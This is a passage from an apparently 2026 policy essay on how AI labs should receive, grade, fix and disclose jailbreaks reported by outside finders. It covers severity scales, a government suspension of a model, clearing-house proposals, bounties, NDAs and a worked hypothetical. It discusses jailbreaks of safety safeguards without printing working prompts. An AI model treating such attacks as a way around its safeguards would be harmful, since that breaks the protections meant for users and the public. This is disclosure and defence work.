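The rule against lowering a score does little to stop a lab from scoring too low initially. Capability gain matters most, because the other axes count only if it scores at least 1. Amazon's jailbreak is CJS-0 if one accepts Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. But if an assessor thinks the jailbreak saved attackers a little time and scores its capability gain as 1, its simplicity and the worldwide publicity also count, and the level could rise considerably.

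Measuring uplift well is hard even for an honest assessor. Suppose a jailbroken model finds 20 of 50 hidden flaws in an invented test, and the best freely available tool finds 15. The jailbroken model scores ten percentage points higher, but the 95% range for the difference, treating the two results as independent, runs from 9 points lower to 29 points higher, so the result could mean no uplift or a great deal. The assessor also has to decide which tools count as available. It isn't obvious whether to include a rival's model that can do the task only after someone jailbreaks it too.

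CVSS, the standard severity score in software security, inspired Anthropic's proposal, and for years US agencies used it to set their repair deadlines. According to Resilient Cyber, the government has since replaced it for that purpose with a method that takes more account of the circumstances, because CVSS ignored whether anyone was exploiting a flaw and whether attackers could reach it. A jailbreak score could fail in the same way, since none of the four axes directly measures what the model is connected to. A technique that is a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot is a serious danger in an agent that controls a company's servers.

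Leaving the decision to a government doesn't solve these problems. The US government acted without a published test of severity. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". Senator Mark Warner accepts that restricting exports of frontier models may sometimes be right, but he called for clear rules and consistent standards in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Anthropic's draft would give officials and labs a shared vocabulary, but it sets no level of severity at which a government should step in.

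### Where will finders take the next one?

Reporting a hacking jailbreak to Anthropic is easier than it was before the suspension. The company opened its public cyber channel, said it was creating a team to watch key reporting channels around the clock, and promised to start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them. It also promised to notify the government of significant ones, so a finder can no longer assume a report will stay with the lab. This may particularly worry researchers outside the United States, because the June order was aimed at foreign users and their own reports could lead to them losing access to the model.

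The severity scale creates a more awkward incentive. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted finder keeps it secret, and gets full marks if it is published. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but it means a finder whose private report is getting nowhere could raise the score by posting the jailbreak online. Assessors can prevent this by raising the level of a private report that deserves it, but the finder has to trust them to do so.

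Going to the government produced much faster results, with the model offline about a day after Jassy's call. That speed could appeal to a company with a grudge against a competitor as much as to a worried researcher, and it could deter anyone who depends on the model for defensive work. An engineer told Herrera and Nolan that even employees at Amazon joked that their company had "snitched".

Ordinary finders can't raise a jailbreak on a call with the White House. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) predicted that a planned federal clearinghouse would sort reports of jailbreaks along with other flaws. The White House launched one, called Gold Eagle, by mid-July. Moussouris describes its job as coordinating scans and repairs for open-source software and critical infrastructure, so it isn't clear whether it could handle a jailbreak report.

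The episode also gave labs and outside experts reasons to keep quiet. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could make labs less open with the government about their models. So far, Anthropic has instead promised officials more access, although it wasn't in a strong position to refuse after losing its best product for 19 days. After Moussouris assessed Amazon's report, an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking dismissed her as a "radical Democrat". Remarks like that may lead other experts to decline when a lab asks for a second opinion, or lead labs to choose reviewers for their politics instead of their knowledge of software flaws.

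## How should a lab work with independent jailbreakers?

A lab should accept jailbreak reports from anyone, all year round, answer them by a deadline, and let finders describe their work publicly once the problem is fixed. For jailbreaks that affect several companies, it should also support a clearing house, a third party that takes in one report, alerts every affected developer and coordinates publication. The hard parts are finding enough people to check reports and giving outsiders some say over how serious a failure is.

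### Who has proposed what

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want change in two stages. Labs would first narrow their NDAs, publish their grading rubrics, keep their reporting channels open all year for many kinds of harm, and regularly share jailbreaks with each other. Later, an independent clearing house would coordinate the work, grade reports, credit finders, and pay them from a fund that the labs contribute to.

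Some of these ideas were raised at a 2024 workshop, where participants called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes for AI and better ways to share findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Longpre and others developed them in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Myers reports in *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that the team was also talking to partners about piloting a Disclosure Coordination Center. The team's plans cover all kinds of flaws, including bias and privacy leaks.

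The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, prefers much narrower information sharing. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies share more when sharing is voluntary, confidential and limited to the most serious risks.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would put the US government in charge. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), written while Fable 5 was still offline, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency take in reports, reproduce each attack and test it on other companies' models. The agencies would then rate each attack by how many requests it works on, whether it keeps working through long tasks, how dangerous the answers are and how many people could obtain it. The government's response would depend on the rating, ranging from a patch to cutting off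 public access.

In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio argues that policymakers often act only after a single release or jailbreak surprises them. It wants them to build ways to assure biological safety before that happens.

| Proposal | Who would run it | What it covers | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Each lab now, an independent body later | Jailbreaks in many areas of harm | The finder, within limits, after a fix or an agreed period |
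| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Jailbreaks and other flaws, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | The companies, which share in confidence |
| CNAS | CAISI and the National Security Agency | Jailbreaks | The government |

The most important difference is in the last column. A government can move quickly and knows about threats that a non-profit doesn't. But after the June order against Fable 5, finders may fear what officials will do with a report, especially if they live outside the United States. So the government should get the serious reports, but it shouldn't be the only recipient or be able to veto publication.

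The proposals are easier to reconcile on scope. A lab can accept every report from the public and forward only those that matter to other labs. The Forum's worry that low-value reports will bury the useful ones is a good reason to limit what labs share with each other, but not what they accept from the public, because a finder often can't tell which category a flaw belongs in.

### A channel that anyone can use

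Many people who look for AI flaws don't know where to report them. *FLARE-AI*, which describes a reporting tool of the same name and a survey of 12 existing systems, found that many researchers hadn't heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels. A lab could solve much of this with one public page. In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four international partners advised software makers to publish how people should submit, test and track reports of flaws (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*), and the same advice would work for jailbreaks.

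The page should ask only for the few details the lab needs. Developers told the FLARE-AI team that they need to know the model, its version, how the person reached it (for instance, through the website or another company's product) and where the person was. Most forms ask only for the model's name or provide a blank box. For jailbreaks, a lab should also ask how many attempts the finder made and how many worked.

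An open channel attracts junk, including reports written with AI, and somebody has to sort it. Suppose a lab receives 2,000 reports in a month, of which 20 describe serious jailbreaks. A computer reruns the jailbreak in every report and grades the answers. If it makes mistakes as often as FAR.AI's automatic graders did, missing 24% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagging 2.3% of the rest, it will send staff about 15 real jailbreaks and 46 false alarms. At an hour each, checking them would take one person less than half a working month.

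The other five real jailbreaks would be among the 1,939 rejected reports. Checking a random tenth of those would find half a jailbreak on average, so random checks are a poor way to recover good reports, though they are a good way to measure the filter's mistakes. Letting finders contest a rejection would probably recover more, since they know which jailbreaks they have tested properly.

### Deadlines for answering and fixing

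Without a deadline, a finder can't tell a slow lab from one that has thrown the report away. Anthropic has already written deadlines for other companies. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out what the company will do from January 2027 when its AI finds a flaw in someone else's software:

- If the maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the flaw to an outside coordinator.
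- If the maintainer is making progress as the 30- or 45-day deadline approaches, Anthropic may allow 14 more days.
- After a patch comes out, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before it publishes the full technical details.

The policy doesn't generally cover reports that outsiders send to Anthropic, but a lab could adopt similar terms for jailbreaks. It could acknowledge a report within three working days, give a first judgment within 15 days and aim for a fix within 30. The finder could announce the weakness after at most 90 days, even if the lab hadn't fixed it.

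A deadline could encourage crude fixes that block innocent requests. To reduce that risk, a lab can limit misuse by other means, such as suspending accounts, while it trains a better classifier. Extending the deadline for labs that can show progress would also help. The finder's announcement would leave out the prompt.

### A published rubric and a right of appeal

When a lab rejects a jailbreak under a private rubric, the finder doesn't learn what was wrong or how to do better. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rubrics detailed enough for an expert in biology or computer security to judge whether a jailbreak qualifies as severe. They would also let finders appeal to an independent expert. The lab could overrule that expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to include these cases in its published statistics.

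A biology rubric could help attackers if it revealed which steps of making a weapon the lab most wants to protect. The lab can avoid this by publishing general criteria, such as how complete and accurate an answer must be, and keeping the test questions private.

Appeals also take some time and money. If 20 finders appealed in a month, and an expert spent four hours on each case at $200 an hour, the bill would be $16,000, less than half of Anthropic's top biology reward. Independence is a harder problem, because an expert whom the lab chooses and pays may favor the lab to keep getting work. A clearing house could choose the expert instead.

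Companies can disagree about the same flaw. In July 2026, the security company Wiz described GhostApproval, a weakness in six AI coding assistants that could trick users into approving changes to files outside their project. According to *Policy Pulse*, Amazon and the coding company Cursor patched the flaw and gave it public reference numbers, and Google also fixed it. Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability, although it had added a relevant warning to its product before receiving the report. GhostApproval is a software flaw, not a jailbreak, but labs' rubrics leave even more room for disagreement about jailbreaks. An outside grader would give customers one assessment to compare with each company's own.

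### What should stay secret?

The strongest reason for an NDA is to keep working prompts and dangerous answers away from attackers, so it should cover those and little else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. They also want exceptions that let researchers notify both governments and other labs whose models have the same weakness.

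Each additional company that receives a jailbreak prompt makes a leak more likely. If each has a 1% chance of leaking it, and the chances are independent, sending it to six companies carries about a 6% chance of at least one leak. But keeping the jailbreak from a vulnerable company leaves its customers exposed. A coordinator can reduce the risk by testing the prompt on each company's model and sending it only to the companies whose models are vulnerable.

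The exception for governments needs careful wording because labs have reason to fear another sudden order. An NDA could name technical bodies, such as CAISI and AISI, that can test a jailbreak before anyone decides what to do about it. It should also let finders use information they had before signing.

### Pay, credit and test accounts

A lab could encourage people to report partial jailbreaks as well as complete ones by paying in proportion to how many of its test questions a jailbreak gets the model to answer, with extra for the hardest questions. Some people would then split one technique into several reports to collect more money. The lab can prevent this by treating related reports as one finding and increasing the reward if the finder extends the technique.

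Giving credit takes a lab little effort and matters a good deal to academics and hobbyists. Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, said academics had told him they wanted to post their findings on Twitter before somebody else did. A lab can remove that pressure by giving each finder a dated receipt and promising to name them, under a pseudonym if they like, when the embargo ends. Finders who don't trust the lab can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their report, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but lets them prove later that the report existed on that date.

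Jailbreakers already compete for recognition, so public credit from labs would not start that competition, though labs might worry that it would. At present, the quickest way to get recognition is to post the prompt on social media.

Free test accounts would help people who can't afford many attempts or can't risk losing the account they use for work. Longpre also said that researchers without connections to the leading labs fear harming their chances of a job there. A separate, labelled account shows that the lab has agreed to the testing. One hundred accounts, each with $500 of usage, would cost at most $50,000, the same as OpenAI's top biology reward. An attacker could apply for one, so the lab should leave every safeguard on, cap the usage and read the conversations. The attacker would then gain little over an ordinary account.

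### Dangerous and disturbing material

People who test models on dangerous subjects often need things an ordinary account doesn't provide, such as the test questions or feedback on which safeguard blocked a request. A lab shouldn't give these to strangers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have their clearing house check the identity of everyone who submits a report, but this goes too far, because Pliny and other pseudonymous jailbreakers might keep posting on X instead of reporting. Only three of the 12 systems that *FLARE-AI* surveyed accept anonymous reports, so people who want to hide their names already have few places to report.

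A lab would do better to vet people according to what they receive from it. Anyone could send a jailbreak under any name, but testers would have to prove who they were to receive sensitive information. Payment may also require a real name, but only the people handling the payment need to know it. Vetting tends to favour people at well-known institutions, so a lab should accept a record of good reports in place of a university address.

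Some of a model's answers harm the testers who read them. A tester who studies self-harm or extreme violence may read hundreds of upsetting answers, and volunteers have no employer to notice when they are struggling. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan doesn't deal with this. A lab could let testers refuse particular subjects, use software to grade most answers so that people read fewer of them, and pay for counselling. Four $150 sessions for each of 50 testers would cost $30,000.

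The lab can rerun a disturbing jailbreak itself instead of asking the finder for more examples, and it can include details of support services in its reply, though it can't take responsibility for everyone who emails it.

Sexual images of children need separate treatment because even sending them as evidence may be a crime. Only one of the 12 surveyed systems offered guidance on this. FLARE-AI's form includes a question about such images at the start and directs anyone reporting them to the proper authorities without accepting the material.

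### Totals that can't hide the failures

Publishing figures on jailbreak reports would show whether a lab acts on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask, for each model, for the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time taken to fix them. A lab that welcomes reports would probably list more jailbreaks than one that ignores them, and might look less safe as a result. Readers should therefore pay more attention to how a lab handled its reports than to how many it received.

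Even the time to fix can mislead. If a lab fixes eight of ten jailbreaks within a week and never fixes the other two, it can truthfully say its fixes took less than a week on average. Labs should instead publish the share of confirmed jailbreaks they fixed within 30 and 90 days, and count those still open as failures. The lab in this example would have to report 80% at both dates. An auditor or a clearing house should check the figures, since the lab decides which reports count as confirmed.

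### How would a clearing house work?

CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, already provides most of the coordination needed for software flaws. People report flaws through its online system, VINCE, and staff can give a flaw a CVE number, a public reference that lets everyone discuss the same problem.

FLARE-AI, which researchers from several universities released on July 1, 2026, is meant to make this system easier to use for AI. A person with a jailbreak that works on many products might want to tell a dozen organisations, which can take a day or more of filling in forms, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. FLARE-AI replaces those forms with one:

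1. The finder says whether the flaw has already hurt anyone, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children.
2. The form shows only the questions that fit those answers. It requires six fields and offers up to 30.
3. The software produces a report that other organisations' computers can read, and suggests where to send it.
4. The finder downloads the report, chooses the recipients or does both. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy.

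If the finder chooses CERT/CC, the report goes into VINCE, where CERT/CC's experts and Carnegie Mellon University's AI security team review it. The university quotes Lauren McIlvenny, who leads that team, as saying that a reporter may spot a problem in one model without checking whether other companies' products share it. The team can check those products too.

FLARE-AI only prepares and sends reports, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house to test each jailbreak, grade it, negotiate a date and host shared data that labs can use to train classifiers.

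Biology would need its own experts, and there is a precedent for coordinating this work. Companies that make synthetic DNA use screening tools to spot orders for dangerous sequences. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi write in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that the most commonly studied flaws tend to appear in several tools at once. A consortium founded in 2024 coordinates the response to them. Jailbreaks that work on several models raise the same problem, and a similar group of biologists could judge the models' answers for a general clearing house.

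### What have the existing bodies done so far?

| Body | Who can send it a jailbreak | What it has done | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Anyone | Published a notice on two jailbreaks that affected several developers | Power to force a fix, and enough analysts for a much larger programme |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Released a working demo that delivers reports to a few organisations | Delivery to most developers, and evidence that it speeds up fixes |
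| Frontier Model Forum | Its six member companies | Shared collections of jailbreaks and safety methods | Reports straight from outsiders, and published totals |
| Gold Eagle, the US clearing house | Unclear | Began taking in software flaws by July 2026 | A stated role for jailbreaks |

The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement is probably the most useful of these for labs today. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in March 2025. They may use shared information only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards or planning tests, and the Forum has set up legal and technical measures to protect trade secrets and prevent breaches of competition law. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says that members have exchanged "security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories" and that this has helped them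 make their models safer.

The Forum doesn't give figures for how much its members share. The agreement leaves out SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. Membership doesn't ensure good defences. Google belongs to the Forum, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the easiest models to break in FAR.AI's audit.

Gold Eagle has the most political support. The White House (2026) announced it with the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, and said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws. It mainly covers ordinary software flaws that people find with AI. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says Gold Eagle doesn't replace existing disclosure programmes.

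A month after the launch, the clearing house's value was still unclear. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Moussouris said that one could be very useful if it checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected, but she doubted that the Treasury had the right relationships for the job. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, an AI coding security company, saw no need for the government to step in. Cohen, of HackerOne, had warned in July that the clearing house might function "like a committee" and stall when the work got hard, according to *Policy Pulse*.

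Gold Eagle could slow down jailbreak reports, because it and FLARE-AI both send reports to CERT/CC through VINCE. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size. Without more analysts, reports could wait for weeks or months. AI companies that want CERT/CC to handle jailbreak reports should therefore help pay for analysts who work only on them.

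A central store of unfixed flaws also attracts hackers because, as Moussouris points out, they could find everything in one place instead of attacking a thousand separate projects. FLARE-AI avoids part of this danger by not storing reports, but CERT/CC has to keep them while it handles a case. CERT/CC could delete the working prompts once every affected lab has confirmed a fix.

Companies may need legal protection before they share much with a government body. Wiley Rein points to a 2015 US law that protects companies from some lawsuits, and gives them some protection under competition law, when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it. Even if it remains in force, a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons may not count as a cyber threat.

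### One report, three labs

In a hypothetical case, a student finds a jailbreak that gets detailed biology answers from three companies' models. Lab A has an invitation-only bounty with a strict NDA. Lab B takes complaints only through feedback buttons. Lab C gives an email address but sends only automatic replies. The dates below are invented, but the labs' present rules resemble real ones.

| Time | Present rules | Proposed rules |
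|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | She applies to Lab A's bounty, presses Lab B's button and emails Lab C | She sends one report to a clearing house |
| By day 5 | Lab C's automatic reply arrives | The clearing house confirms the jailbreak, a biologist grades it, and all three labs and CAISI receive an alert. A 90-day embargo begins |
| By day 14 | Lab A accepts her, and she signs the NDA and submits the jailbreak | Lab A blocks the technique on day 12 and shares examples for training classifiers |
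| By day 25 | Lab A is still assessing the report | Lab B blocks it with the help of Lab A's examples. Lab C has said nothing for 20 days, so the clearing house contacts its management |
| By day 45 | Lab A blocks the technique. She needs its permission to tell Lab B how the jailbreak works | Lab C is still vulnerable |
| Day 95 | Nothing changes | The clearing house publishes a notice that credits and pays her, gives the severity and names Lab C as still vulnerable. It withholds the prompt |
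| Day 105 | Nothing changes | Lab C, under pressure from customers, blocks the technique |
| Day 200 | A stranger posts a similar jailbreak online | |
| Day 210 | Labs B and C block it | |

Under the present rules, the three labs are vulnerable for 45, 210 and 210 days after the discovery, or 465 days in all. The proposed rules cut this to 12, 25 and 105 days, or 142 in all. More than half of the improvement comes from Lab B, which was willing to fix the problem but had no way to receive a useful report. Lab C fixes the problem sooner only because the notice embarrasses it. If it didn't care about publicity, the clearing house could do little more than warn Lab C's customers.

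The comparison also depends on how quickly the clearing house acts. If the report waited 60 days for an analyst, every later step would happen 60 days later and the total would rise to 322. That is still better than 465, but Lab A would fix its model on day 72 instead of day 45. Finders should therefore be free to write to a lab and a clearing house at the same time, and labs should keep their own channels open even after a good clearing house exists.

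### What outsiders can't replace

Independent jailbreakers usually get access to a model on the same day as attackers. If a jailbreaker finds a serious weakness an hour after launch, the lab has already exposed the public to it. Only testing before release can prevent that, and most of this testing has to happen inside the lab, where staff can examine unfinished models and change the safeguards as they go.

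Labs also need experts under contract. Volunteers choose what to test and can stop at any time, so dull or unpleasant subjects may go untested. A contract can require a biologist to check whether the model's answers would work, or a specialist to spend six weeks on one safeguard. It can also set rules for handling material that an ordinary person shouldn't possess.

Neither volunteers nor contractors can make a lab open its records. Only a government can do that, by requiring audits. Illinois became the first US state to require audits for frontier AI when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to *Policy Pulse*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will need an independent safety audit every year from January 2028. They will also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious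 injury.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing creates a duty to report to a regulator. It also says that vague definitions would produce too many reports, and that a duty to report doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond. Its members would bear these duties, so they have an interest in keeping them light. Still, it's sensible to treat a jailbreak that a tester found and nobody misused as a near miss, which a lab can share voluntarily, and to keep the 72-hour rule for real emergencies.

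Near misses should be part of the yearly audit. A jailbreaker can show that a safeguard failed but can't see whether the lab had ignored earlier warnings about it. An auditor with access to the lab's inbox could randomly pick 50 of the past year's jailbreak reports and find out what the lab did about each.
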